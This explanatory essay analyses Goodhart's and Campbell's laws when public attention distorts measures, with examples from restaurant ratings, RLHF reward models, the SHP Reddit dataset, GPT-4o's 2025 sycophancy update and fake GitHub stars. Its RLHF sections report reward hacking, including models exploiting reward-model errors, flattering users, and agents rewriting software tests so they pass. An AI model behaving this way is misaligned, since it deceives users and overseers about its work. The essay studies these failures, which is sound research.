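In causal Goodhart, the goal causes the proxy, or some third thing causes both, so raising the proxy by other means does not change the goal. In Garrabrant's example, someone who wants to be taller notices that basketball players are tall and starts practising basketball. Demski and Garrabrant use the example of carrying an umbrella to make it rain. Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example in 2017, but Ashton's *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning* has since shown that standard learning algorithms can make this mistake. In a simple test, the mistake was made by an algorithm that learns off-policy, meaning from actions that its current strategy did not necessarily choose, but not by one that learns from its own current behaviour.

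Manheim and Garrabrant describe three places where a regulator can intervene. The first is a shared cause, as when a teacher drills general test-taking skills and two tests become less correlated with each other. The second is an intermediate step between the goal and the metric. The third is the metric itself, as when a teacher alters grades. Altering only some grades makes them less useful, but not useless. A crowd of strangers has much the same effect on a city's ratings, because it changes some of them without changing the food.

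However, nobody is using the crowd to improve the food or even the rating. Garrabrant's test is that the causal effect disappears if the decision-maker only picks cases that already have a high proxy value, without doing anything to raise it. An editor who only picks highly rated restaurants still gets the viral ones, which also counts against calling this causal Goodhart. For this editor, the problem is regressional or extremal.

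Manheim draws a similar line in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* (2018). A regulator's mistaken belief about causes can lead to a regressional or extremal problem, while causal Goodhart requires the regulator's action to change the causal structure. In his example, someone removes birds that eat crops and overlooks that the birds also eat other pests. By the same reasoning, a drug regulator has a causal problem if its own announcement becomes the news, but not if it only reads the counts without realising that news stories affect reporting.

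Manheim and Garrabrant's windmill example is close to this second situation. Someone uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, but many windmills in one area slow the wind enough to make the model wrong. The model was accurate before the windmills were built, and the builder may have understood it perfectly. Similarly, suppose the FDA warns doctors about a drug and then tracks the number of reports of harm to see whether the harm has fallen. If the warning prompts more people to report, the count may rise even as patients become safer.

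It is less clear whether this happens often, since Hoffman and colleagues found almost no sign that FDA alerts increase reporting. A safer example is probably a review site whose own list of trending places sends crowds to restaurants, at least if the site also uses the ratings to choose which restaurants to recommend.

### Adversarial: someone makes or exploits the attention

In adversarial Goodhart, a decision-maker who optimises a proxy gives other people a reason to tie their own goals to it. For example, aspiring professional basketball players may lie about their height when height is used as a proxy for ability. In Garrabrant's model, an agent with a different goal competes with the decision-maker for the same resources. The agent makes high values of the proxy coincide with what the agent wants, so that they no longer coincide with the decision-maker's goal. *Goodhart's Curse*, an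 Arbital article on AI alignment, gives the example of IBM, which once paid programmers per line of code. Paying this way weakens any link between the number of lines and productivity.

A video that goes viral by chance doesn't fit this variant, but a publicity campaign can. The relevant model is what Manheim and Garrabrant call the *cobra effect*, after a story, possibly untrue, that the British in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them. The reward adds the regulator's metric to whatever the agent already wanted:

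$$G_{\text{agent, after}} = G_{\text{agent, before}} + M_{\text{regulator}}.$$

The agent then finds a cause of the metric that was constant or unobserved when the regulator set up the scheme, and changes it. Attention is a good candidate. Nobody had reason to include it in the model while every restaurant had its usual level of attention, but a publicist whose pay depends on the rating has an incentive to draw more attention to a restaurant.

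People who exploit attention they did not create are harder to place. If Ioannidis and colleagues were right to suspect that journals published COVID-19 papers partly for the citations, the editors were selecting papers under an incentive, which Manheim and Garrabrant call a *non-causal cobra effect*.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* also points out that the adversarial variant is defined by agents, while the regressional and extremal variants are defined by statistics. Manheim replied that every failure involving several agents is also a type of single-agent failure, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. A case can therefore belong to two variants at once. If the owner of a mediocre restaurant pays for a flood of attention that puts the restaurant at the top of the list, the failure is adversarial because of the owner's motive and may also be extremal because of its statistics.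 A viral video could produce the same statistics without being adversarial.

### Is it all just distribution shift?

One objection is that the distinction between attention and optimisation is only verbal, because in each case people learn how a measure behaves under one distribution and then use it under another. Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, calls adversarial Goodhart "just a special case" of an environment that has changed since the learning took place. The typology's category of *transfer failure* covers knowledge that was right at first but is out of date when someone acts on it, whether because of ordinary changes in the environment or because of processes that optimise against the decision-maker.

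Machine-learning research uses similar language. According to *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), optimising against a learned reward model "effectively constitutes a distributional shift". OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* measures the amount of optimisation by how far the new distribution is from the original one, using a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If shifts of the same size always had the same effect, it would hardly matter whether a newspaper or an optimiser caused them.

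In the simple model, selection and an attention shock can shift the joint distribution of score and quality by the same divergence but affect average quality differently. Before any shock, an item's score is M = G + e, where G is its quality and e is noise. If an editor keeps the top 13.5% of items by score, the divergence between the selected items and the full set is −ln 0.135, or about 2. A uniform attention shock that adds 2 to every score also produces a divergence of 2. The average score is about 2.3 higher among the editor's picks and 2 higher after the shock. Average quality is 1.1 higher among the editor's picks, but the shock doesn't change it.

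The direction of the shift matters as well as its size. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how stronger optimisation concentrates the distribution where the proxy is high. The proxy is also most likely to exceed the goal there. Arbital illustrates this with ten possible actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. The other five each lose $20, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Every estimate is right on average, yet someone who picks the action with the highest estimate will choose one of the bad five about nine times in ten. A larger set of options makes this problem worse because it contains more large errors.

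A viral video features a restaurant because of its owner's story, regardless of whether the existing rating is too high or too low. The video can push the rating in either direction, and the resulting errors may average zero across the city. Nor do the errors grow because an editor considers more restaurants. Mateusz makes the related point that a plan designed for random noise will probably fail if an adversary has chosen the noise. This weakens the objection, since two changes that call for different plans differ in more than name.

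Demski and Garrabrant describe a method, *quantilisation*, that separates the two causes. It chooses at random from the top fraction *f* of a trusted set of options instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. If the average overestimate across the whole set is at most *c*, the expected overestimate of the chosen option is at most *c/f*. Attention can raise *c*, and stricter selection lowers *f*. In the second city, attention adds 10 points to 1% of restaurants, so it contributes 0.1 to *c*. It inflates the average score of the top 5% by 2 points and that of the top 1% by 10, exactly 0.1/*f* in both cases. Doubling the attention or halving the length of the list would double the limit, but the editor controls only the length of the list.

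The argument from direction has a weakness, because attention often depends on the score. Bestseller lists, for example, send buyers to books that already sell well, including those that got there by luck. If items with higher scores receive more attention than others of equal quality, the process favours high values of the proxy and counts as optimisation pressure, even if nobody designed it that way. It doesn't count if attention depends only on something unrelated to the score, such as the owner's life story. In many real crowds, attention presumably depends on both.

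### Does optimisation have to be the cause?

Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the term *Goodhart effect* for a collapse that optimisation causes, and most later definitions agree. The entry on *Goodhart's law* on the forum LessWrong, last edited in July 2026, also requires the proxy to be a target of optimisation pressure. Neth, in the forthcoming philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization*, says roughly that proxy failure happens when maximising the proxy eventually lowers the true value.

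Neth gives an example in which happiness, *x*, and beauty, *y*, together have a value of *x + y*, and limited resources keep 2^*x* + 2^*y* at or below 20. Starting with 3 of each gives a total of 6. Maximising happiness alone raises *x* to about 4.25 but reduces *y* to zero, so the total falls to about 4.25. The basic model has no uncertainty and the proxy equals *x* exactly, so the model cannot represent a news story that changes how happy people say they are without making them any happier.

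One way to test the definition is to ask what would happen if nobody optimised. Demski and Garrabrant say that the four variants tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimisation power, in the order regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial. Without optimisation, none of them would appear, but the uneven attention shock would still weaken the correlation between score and quality. By this test, the definition is right to exclude pure drift.

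The test is less helpful when both causes are present. The second city's bad list needed both viral attention and selection. Without the attention, the top 1% would have had an average quality of 1.88, and without selection there would have been no list. Manheim and Garrabrant would presumably call this a Goodhart effect, since their case of an ignored additional cause has the same structure. So a failure can count as a Goodhart effect even if outside attention helped to produce it, as long as someone also selects on the measure.

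The definition also fits the regressional variant awkwardly, because the relation between proxy and goal does not really collapse there. Mateusz offers a broader definition, under which a Goodhart failure occurs when the target changes less favourably than expected and hindsight shows that a different action would have been better. This would cover a hospital opening a ward because healthy but worried people have searched for flu symptoms. But it's hard to see what the broader definition would exclude, since the examples of mistakes in this typology even include the old belief that planets move in circles.

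The narrower definition seems more useful because it comes with a prediction that enough pressure will make a proxy fail, and with the suggestion that easing the pressure may help. Neither applies to a measure that nobody is optimising. A reader commenting on Manheim's post sensibly suggests two causes of "proxy drift". Either someone optimises the proxy beyond the range in which it is valid, or the surroundings change in a way that nobody knew would matter. Attention-driven drift has the second cause, though it can create the conditions for any of the four variants.

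The second column of the table below follows Manheim and Garrabrant, except in the last row. The attention cases and the judgements of fit are inferences.

| Variant | What produces the failure | Nearest attention case (inferred) | Fit (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Someone selects on a measure that contains noise | Publicity adds different errors to different restaurants' ratings | Partial: attention adds noise, but the effect needs selection |
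| Extremal | Selection reaches values where the old relation no longer holds | The pandemic brings some papers extraordinary numbers of citations | Partial: the relation breaks in a similar way, but no selector caused the move |
| Ignored additional cause, which leads to regressional or extremal Goodhart | Someone selects on a measure without allowing for one of its causes | One restaurant in a hundred goes viral, and an editor lists the top scorers | Close: the equation is the same, but attention became a problem only after people had learned the relation |
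| Causal | The regulator's own action changes the relation | A safety warning prompts more reports of side effects | Good if the regulator's announcement draws the attention, poor for outside publicity |
| Adversarial | An agent with different goals manipulates or selects on the measure | An owner pays for publicity to raise a rating | Good if an agent makes or exploits the attention, otherwise none |
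| None of the four | Nobody optimises the measure | A viral story changes ratings that nobody selects on | Pure attention-driven drift, outside the definition |

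## What happens when someone selects or trains on a measure that attention has shifted?

Goodhart's law doesn't apply to ratings distorted by a viral story until someone selects on them, which usually happens before long. Editors print lists of the best-rated restaurants, and AI companies train models on votes. Both look for the highest values of a measure that attention may already have shifted.

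### The top 1%, before and after the shock

In the model M = G + bA + e, quality *G* and ordinary error *e* each have a variance of 1. Suppose an editor keeps the top 1% of items by score. For a normal distribution, the average of the top 1% lies 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. Before any shock, *M* has a standard deviation of √2, so the selected items score 3.77 on average. Quality accounts for half the variance of *M*, so it contributes half of that average, or 1.88, and error contributes the rest.

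The uneven shock raises the variance of *M* from 2 to 6. The selected items now have an average score of 6.53, but only a sixth of that, 1.09, comes from quality. The score overstates quality by 5.44, of which 4.35 comes from attention.

| | Average *G*, all items | Average *M* − *G*, all items | Average *G*, top 1% | Average *M* − *G*, top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shock | 0 | 0 | 1.88 | 1.88 |
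| Uniform shock | 0 | 2 | 1.88 | 3.88 |
| Uneven shock | 0 | 0 | 1.09 | 5.44 |

The uneven shock inflates some items' scores more than others, and selection favours the inflated ones. The shock alone produces no average overstatement and selection alone produces 1.88, so most of the 5.44 comes from the combination. A uniform shock doesn't combine with selection this way, because the editor still picks the same items. It increases the overstatement by exactly 2.

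The list's average score rose from 3.77 to 6.53 while its quality fell by about two-fifths, so an editor who watches only the scores would think the list had improved. Stricter selection can restore the lost quality, but to return to an average quality of 1.88, the editor would have to keep about one item in 190,000 instead of one in 100.

### Why the tail of the error matters

Stricter selection helps here only because the errors are normally distributed, which makes very large ones extremely rare. Among the very highest scorers the correlation between *M* and *G* approaches zero, but average quality still rises without limit as the cut-off rises. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* calls this outcome benign, and calls the effect weak if average quality never exceeds some level below its maximum and strong if it falls to its minimum.

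*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* analyses other error distributions when quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the error follows an exponential distribution, stricter selection eventually increases only the error, while average quality stays constant. If the error follows a power law, under which huge values are much more common, average quality rises at first and then falls back to what a random pick would give.

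The fall happens because the higher the threshold a power-law error has to pass, the more it exceeds that threshold on average. For example, suppose the cut-off is 10 and the density of the error falls as the power 3.5 of its size. An item of quality 1 needs an error of at least 9 to pass, and the items that pass score 16 on average. An item of quality 0 needs an error of at least 10, and those that pass score 16.7 on average. The worst items are therefore less likely to pass, but those that do score slightly higher on average.

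Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a more general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the goal's average value approaches its level without selection as selection gets stricter, because an extreme score then almost always comes from an enormous error. If the error instead has a light enough tail and the goal has no upper limit, stricter selection raises the goal's average value without limit.

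Light tails are not always enough. When goal and error are related, the benign result for normal distributions holds only if the goal varies more than the error. After the uneven shock, the error has a variance of 5, so this condition fails. Suppose scandals draw most of the attention, so that attention and quality have a correlation of −0.75. The top 1% by score then has an average quality of −0.77, worse than a random pick.

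### Is viral attention the dangerous case?

None of these papers measures public attention, so whether it has heavy tails can only be inferred. Totals such as votes, downloads and citations probably do. Stanford researchers who collected Reddit discussions report that the number of comments per post follows a Pareto distribution, which is a power law. Citations to COVID-19 articles had a standard deviation about eight times their mean. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* suggests that feedback loops between an algorithm and its users may produce heavy tails, and popular items tend to attract further attention.

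An average on a five-star scale is safer than a measure with no upper limit, because publicity can't distort it by more than four stars. How much the goal itself varies also matters. If the usefulness of scientific papers varies as widely as the attention they receive, a paper with 30,000 citations may really be extraordinarily useful.

Selection also has to be much stricter in some cases than in others before it does harm. For a goal with an upper limit and an error that follows a power law, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* gives a rough rule, based on a calculation for very small errors. Under that rule, a correlation of 0.99 between measure and goal would not justify keeping less than the top 14%. In another of the paper's examples, both goal and error follow power laws, and the harm appears only when someone keeps about one item in four million, which is stricter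 than most selection in practice.

Attention may also follow some other heavy-tailed distribution, such as the log-normal. The paper has no proof for that case, but its numerical calculations show average quality rising, falling and then rising again as selection becomes stricter. These calculations may be unreliable, according to the paper. In the city where one restaurant in a hundred goes viral, average quality similarly drops to zero in the top 1% but recovers to 1.24 in the top 0.1%. By then the list contains only viral restaurants, which all gained the same 10 points, so the differences between their scores reflect quality again. Under a power law, the viral restaurants would have gained very different amounts, and this recovery wouldn't happen.

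### How training pushes against the errors of a reward model

AI developers select on human judgments on a much larger scale than any editor. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the usual procedure. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then train a reward model that gives every answer *y* a score *r(y)*, so that the gap between two scores predicts the choice:

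$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}}.$$

Next they train a language model to produce answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. This stage relies on the scores rather than on people's judgments, so it favours answers that the reward model overrates as well as answers that people would like.

Attention can affect the labels, and the harm seems to depend on whether the cause is visible in the text. Suppose a forum comment wins a vote because a newspaper linked to it. Nothing in the wording explains the win, so the label is random noise to a reward model that receives only the text. Enough other labels will average it out. But if a crowd of newcomers arrives at a science forum and votes for jokes, the reward model can learn that jokes earn high scores. More votes from the same crowd would make this error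 more stable, and training would then produce more jokes. This is an inference from how reward models learn, not an experimental result.

The best-known experiment on the second stage, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used no human judges. A large "gold" reward model took their place and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised against them and checked the results with the gold model. In one method, best-of-*n*, a language model generates *n* answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Let *d* be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and the optimised output. The gold score then followed

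$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where α and β depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data. The gold score rises until *d* = α/2β and then falls, while the smaller model's score keeps rising. The paper attributes the fall mostly to extremal Goodhart. More labels made it milder, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely did better than chance.

The gold model never changed, so a shift in the judges cannot have caused the fall, and the experiment could not have detected an attention shock. The paper mentions a second source of error, the gap between the labels and what people actually want, but leaves it out of the experiment. An attention shock would widen that gap.

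Work since 2022 has found the same rise and fall in other settings. According to a survey by Wang and colleagues, it also occurs with methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Collecting new human feedback and retraining the reward model slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before. The survey also covers active manipulation, such as agents that rewrite software tests to pass them.

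Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given number of labels can support. In their model, the gain in true quality over the original system is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pN)\}}.$$

Here *N* is the number of comparisons, *K* is the permitted divergence, σ is the standard deviation of quality among possible answers, and *p* is the share of those answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise this limit and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Extra labels raise the limit slowly. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million increases the square root of log *N* by only about 22%. A law of this form closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, which again used a large reward model in place of people.

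Random mistakes in the labels did not change the form of the law, which supports the idea that noise from attention mostly averages out. But the mistakes in the model are independent of each other, while a crowd that votes for jokes makes the same mistake repeatedly.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a gold judge on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, counting the story with more votes as the better one. The data set's compilers had filtered the pairs by vote margin, engagement, posting time and length. The judge agreed with the votes on 79% of the pairs it had not seen. The researchers then trained smaller judges on its verdicts and used them to train language models to write stories.

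One of these writers reached a rating of 803 on the gold judge's scale, which works like a chess rating, and then fell to 501 with further training. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate, matching the gold judge's choices more often than judges that answered at once, but their writers reached a lower peak in seven of eight comparisons. The two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods, so the reasoning itself may not have caused the lower peaks.

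Since the gold judge stayed fixed, the fall from 803 to 501 is a Goodhart effect. The experiment cannot show whether attention had distorted the votes beforehand. If outside crowds had pushed up a certain kind of story, the gold judge would have learned to score that kind higher, and producing more of it would have registered as progress.

### Reddit votes as training labels

The Stanford researchers built the Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) data set to train reward models. It contains about 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 Reddit forums on subjects from cooking to legal advice. Both comments in a pair answer the same post, and votes determine which one counts as more helpful.

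Raw vote totals would be a poor guide because an earlier comment has more time to collect votes. SHP therefore includes a pair of comments only if the one with the higher score came later. Suppose 1,000 people see an early comment and 4% vote for it, while 500 see a later one and 10% vote for it. The later comment wins by 50 votes to 40 despite its smaller audience, so SHP includes the pair. If the early comment had won, SHP would exclude the pair, because the lead might have come from exposure alone. Applying this rule requires knowing only which comment had the advantage, not how many people saw each one.

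SHP's posting-time rule works less well against an attention shock. If a popular account elsewhere links to the later comment, that comment may have had the larger audience despite being posted later. The rule also doesn't account for who votes. When a post on a history forum goes viral, people who know little about history can outvote the regulars on both comments, regardless of when the comments were posted. These weaknesses follow from the rule's design, and SHP's documentation doesn't estimate how many labels they affect.

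The documentation does discuss herding, in which people are more likely to vote for a comment that already has a high score. In an online exchange, *Is sorting method considered during data collection?*, a user asked about Reddit showing popular comments first. SHP's makers replied that the winning comment was posted later, so it must have overcome the other comment's advantages at some point, even if it then benefited from the same ones. They considered the direction of the preference valid, but granted that the score is "not an unbiased estimate" of how much people like a comment, and that early voters have more influence than later ones.

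They also recommend using only pairs in which the winner has more than twice the loser's score, because random variation in the votes is less likely to have reversed the result. Models trained on this smaller set predicted the remaining labels better. But those labels come from votes too, so the improvement doesn't show that the models judge helpfulness better. Going viral would also tend to give a comment a large lead.

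The researchers were already selecting on popularity before the labelling began. They started with the 1,000 highest-scoring posts of all time in each forum and searched for similar ones. They took no more than 50 comments from any post so that a few huge discussions wouldn't dominate the data.

Turning votes into pairs may help keep the reward model's errors from being heavy-tailed, though this is again an inference. A comment that wins by 30,000 votes produces the same label as one that wins by three, so the vote totals of viral comments don't enter the model directly. Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models and found scores that mostly looked light-tailed. A developer who trained a model to predict raw vote counts would lose this protection.

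Researchers still use SHP, but they don't always repeat its caveats. *Pref-CTRL* (2026) says only that the comment with the higher rating counts as preferred. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) explains the rule about posting times, but it measures success on the SHP forums with a preference model whose training data included SHP. If attention had biased the votes, the bias would be in both the training labels and the test, so the results would not reveal it.

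### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company finished the release on 25 April and began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes ChatGPT's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably increased the sycophancy, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers.

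The OpenAI update is mainly evidence of optimisation pressure. User ratings had presumably always favoured agreeable answers to some extent, and the problem appeared once training pushed harder towards high ratings. Wang and colleagues describe the same mechanism in general terms, in which people tend to prefer answers that confirm their views, the reward model learns this preference, and training amplifies it. None of these steps requires a change in who is rating or why. However, the evidence does not isolate the effect of the thumbs-up signal, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment.

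OpenAI then selected on much the same measure a second time. Before the release, it tested the new model with a small group of users and looked at their ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used it. The results were good, as expected of a model trained partly to earn high ratings. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well.

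ChatGPT's users had changed as well. OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gives a figure of 500 million weekly users, and its later account says that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier. Someone who wants comfort may press thumbs-up for different reasons from someone who wants working code, so the meaning of a thumbs-up could have drifted, though OpenAI doesn't report that it did. A gradual change in users cannot by itself explain why the behaviour arrived with one update. It could have made the thumbs-up signal worse before OpenAI began to train on it, but showing that would require ratings broken down by user and purpose, which neither account provides.

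According to the first account, OpenAI "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully allow for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. This could refer to drift, but it more likely means that an answer that pleases someone today may not serve them well over months. If so, the thumbs-up was always a poor proxy for long-term satisfaction.

### When the same person answers differently

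Human feedback can change even when nothing draws new people in and nobody trains on the answers. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six cases came up twice in every session, with the patients' details reordered to make the repeats harder to recognise.

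On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated case 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. They were less consistent on hard cases, where each patient had several points in their favour. Some people also seemed to change how they decided. The researchers fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session and found that a person's models matched slightly less closely when the sessions were further apart.

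These changes made people harder to predict. Error rates were 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable group, depending on the type of model. In three of four tests, predictions for the least stable group also became significantly worse as time passed after training.

Some participants in the study by Keswani and colleagues relied on fewer and fewer of the patients' characteristics. The researchers could not tell from the choices alone whether these people had worked out what mattered to them or had grown tired and stopped reading carefully. A developer would want to follow the first kind of change and ignore the second. The researchers conclude that future studies should ask people for their reasons as well as their choices.

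The study offers a rough baseline for judging attention-driven drift. Up to a fifth of answers may change within two weeks without any publicity, so if a person gives a different answer after a burst of publicity, the publicity may not be the cause. The baseline may be too low for longer periods or less careful raters, because the study lasted only days and about two-thirds of the people who passed its checks for careless answering did not complete three sessions.

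## Does Campbell's law apply when attention is manufactured? The case of GitHub stars

People's judgments can change without anyone intending it, but some people deliberately create attention because they gain from a higher score. This *manufactured attention* occurs on GitHub, a website where programmers share software. Every project there displays the number of users who have clicked its "Star" button. A project may gain stars because strangers notice it, because its developer publicises it at a good moment, or because someone buys them. A visitor who sees only the total can't tell which of these happened.

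### Campbell's two claims

Donald Campbell, an American social psychologist, worked on methods for finding out whether public programmes work. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), he argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more subject it becomes to "corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to distort the process behind it. He called these two laws, one about the indicator and one about the activity it describes, though most people quote them as one.

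Police clearance rates, the share of crimes that a department solves, illustrate both effects. Some American departments came under pressure when their rates were low. Officers then failed to record complaints, or recorded them only after solving the crime, which corrupted the indicator. The pressure also distorted justice. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, and Skolnick, whose research Campbell cites, believed that many of these confessions were false.

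Campbell's law applies only when people use the indicator to make decisions. In his Chicago example, people trusted the census and distrusted the vote count, even though elaborate precautions protected the votes and hardly any protected the census. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had long decided who received jobs, money and power, while until recently nobody had used the census for political decisions. He described his evidence as mostly anecdotal.

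The Chicago census was still wrong in one respect, because it missed many young Black men. Campbell also remarked that recorded crime often changes because the police have changed what they do, not because people commit more or fewer crimes. If a force sends out more patrols for reasons unrelated to its statistics, the figures change much as they would after an attention shock. Campbell's law covers neither of these errors, since both can occur without anyone wanting a particular number.

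### How this differs from Goodhart's law

Goodhart's original remark was about a statistical regularity that collapses under pressure, not about damage to the underlying activity. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, contrasts Campbell's interest in participants who exploit a metric with Goodhart's interest in inferences that break down when the rules change. Banks and borrowers who adapt to a new monetary policy can make the central bank's equations unreliable without wanting to falsify the money supply.

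Manheim and Garrabrant place Campbell's law under adversarial Goodhart. In their model, an agent sees which metric the regulator uses and then chooses a metric of its own:

$$M_R = G_R + X, \qquad M_A = G_A \cdot X.$$

Suppose the regulator is a programmer who picks software by its stars, $M_R$. The programmer wants useful software, $G_R$, but stars also depend on publicity, $X$. The agent is a publisher who earns $G_A$ when people install a project. Unlike in the cobra effect, the programmer doesn't offer the publisher a reward, because the publisher already has a reason to want the project chosen.

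The publisher can take over the programmer's selection by choosing which projects to withdraw. Let $G_R$, $G_A$ and $X$ be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. At first, the top tenth of projects by stars are no more profitable to the publisher than the rest. The publisher then withdraws every project for which $G_A \cdot X$ is negative, leaving only projects that are above average in both profit and publicity or below average in both. About 95% of the top tenth by stars now have above-average publicity, and so above-average profit. The average $G_A$ in that group rises from 0 to 0.72.

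In this example the software on the programmer's list is as useful as before, with an average $G_R$ of 1.24, so the programmer has no reason to notice anything. A stricter publisher would do more harm, because keeping only projects with a very high $M_A$ favours extreme values of $X$, and the programmer's list would then depend more on publicity and less on usefulness. Manheim and Garrabrant note that $G_A$ and $M_A$ are uncorrelated before the regulator selects, but this holds only if $X$ has mean zero, as it does here.

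### What stars are for, and who relies on them

According to Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, some users star a project to bookmark it, others to recommend it to their followers, and others to support its developer. Stars can also bring a project more attention. They appear in followers' news feeds and help a project reach GitHub's Trending page, and visitors may take them as a sign that the software is good.

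Campbell's condition clearly holds. *What's in a GitHub Star?* (2018) reports that three out of four of the 791 developers surveyed consider the number of stars before using or contributing to a project. According to *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2026), investors look at stars when assessing start-ups, and some programmers inflate their counts to impress employers. But earlier research that He and colleagues cite found only a moderate correlation between stars and actual use, so for someone choosing software, the count is a rough proxy even when nobody has tampered with it.

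### When other people notice a project

*This Is Damn Slick!* (Fang, Lamba and colleagues, 2022) uses 44,544 tweets about 2,370 GitHub projects to measure the effect of outside publicity. It compares each project with up to five others that had grown at a similar rate but that nobody was tweeting about at the time. A burst of tweets raised new stars by about 7% and new code contributors by about 2%. The typical burst brought slightly more than one extra star, and only about one project in 250 gained a contributor.

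Some of these tweets came from the projects' own contributors. Fang and colleagues estimate that bursts of tweets written mainly by contributors attracted 38% fewer new stars than other bursts. Readers may discount self-promotion, or the contributors' followers may already have known about the project. Either way, the star count depends partly on who publicised the project, which someone looking at the count later can't see.

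GitHub's Trending page can bring a project much more attention than a few tweets. *Herding a Deluge of Good Samaritans* (Maldeniya, Budak and colleagues, 2020) examined 1,107 cases in which a project reached the page's top five. Many newcomers arrived, but most made brief and shallow contributions. The original teams did less development and spent more time answering requests and reviewing other people's work. According to a summary by the University of Michigan School of Information, response times rose by 30% for issues, which include bug reports, and by 42% for proposed changes to the code.

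This looks similar to the harm in Campbell's second claim, because the attention disrupted the work that stars are supposed to reflect. But the teams were overwhelmed, not corrupt, and this could happen without anyone inflating a number. A crowd of that size would presumably have caused the same trouble for a project whose stars nobody used for decisions.

### When the developer plans the burst

Developers can also start a burst themselves. *Understanding the Factors that Impact the Popularity of GitHub Repositories* (2016) describes a survey of developers whose projects had suddenly become popular. Of the 14 who replied, 11 credited posts on social media, mostly on Hacker News, a site where users submit links and vote on them. One had posted their own project there, and users' votes kept it on the front page for more than 24 hours. GitHub then prolonged the burst by featuring the project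 on its Explore page for about a week.

Self-promotion of this kind is common. *Social Media Reactions to Open Source Promotions* (Meakpaiboonwattana, Tarntong et al., 2025) analysed 2,195 Hacker News posts about AI projects and found that at least 19% of the posters were contributors to the project they posted about. Most posts appeared within a week of the project's creation. Among 163 projects that were already at least six months old, stars and contributors increased significantly in the month after the post, though the test had no comparison group.

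*Launch-Day Diffusion* (Kraishan, 2025) tracked 138 AI projects that appeared on Hacker News in 2024 and 2025. They gained an average of 121 stars within 24 hours and 289 within a week, though a few viral projects raised these averages well above the medians. Projects posted at the best hours, from noon to early evening UTC, gained about 200 more stars than those posted at the worst.

Kraishan does not claim that posting time caused this gap. If it did, two equally good tools could end up 200 stars apart, since the time of day doesn't change the software. But experienced teams with better software may also know when to post. The text describes a regression that controls for things like a project's age and earlier stars, while the results table marks the figure of 200 as unadjusted. The study also doesn't establish who wrote the posts, so strangers probably wrote some of those it counts as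 "launches". Kraishan still suggests that developers use the findings to optimise their timing, and anyone who does so to gain stars is putting pressure on the measure.

### When someone buys the stars

Merchants sell GitHub stars for as little as $0.10 each, usually in batches of 50 or 100. Some users trade stars with each other, and OceanBase, a database project, offered gifts to people who starred it. He et al. count stars from all these sources as fake, and GitHub's rules forbid them.

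He and colleagues built a tool to search for fake stars among the 326 million given between July 2019 and December 2024. It looks for two patterns:

- In the *low-activity signature*, an account stars one project, does at most one other thing there on the same day, and then does nothing else on GitHub.
- In the *lockstep signature*, a group of at least 50 accounts stars at least 10 of the same projects, and each project receives stars from at least half of the group within 30 days. A seller who uses the same accounts for many customers and promises quick delivery will tend to produce this pattern.

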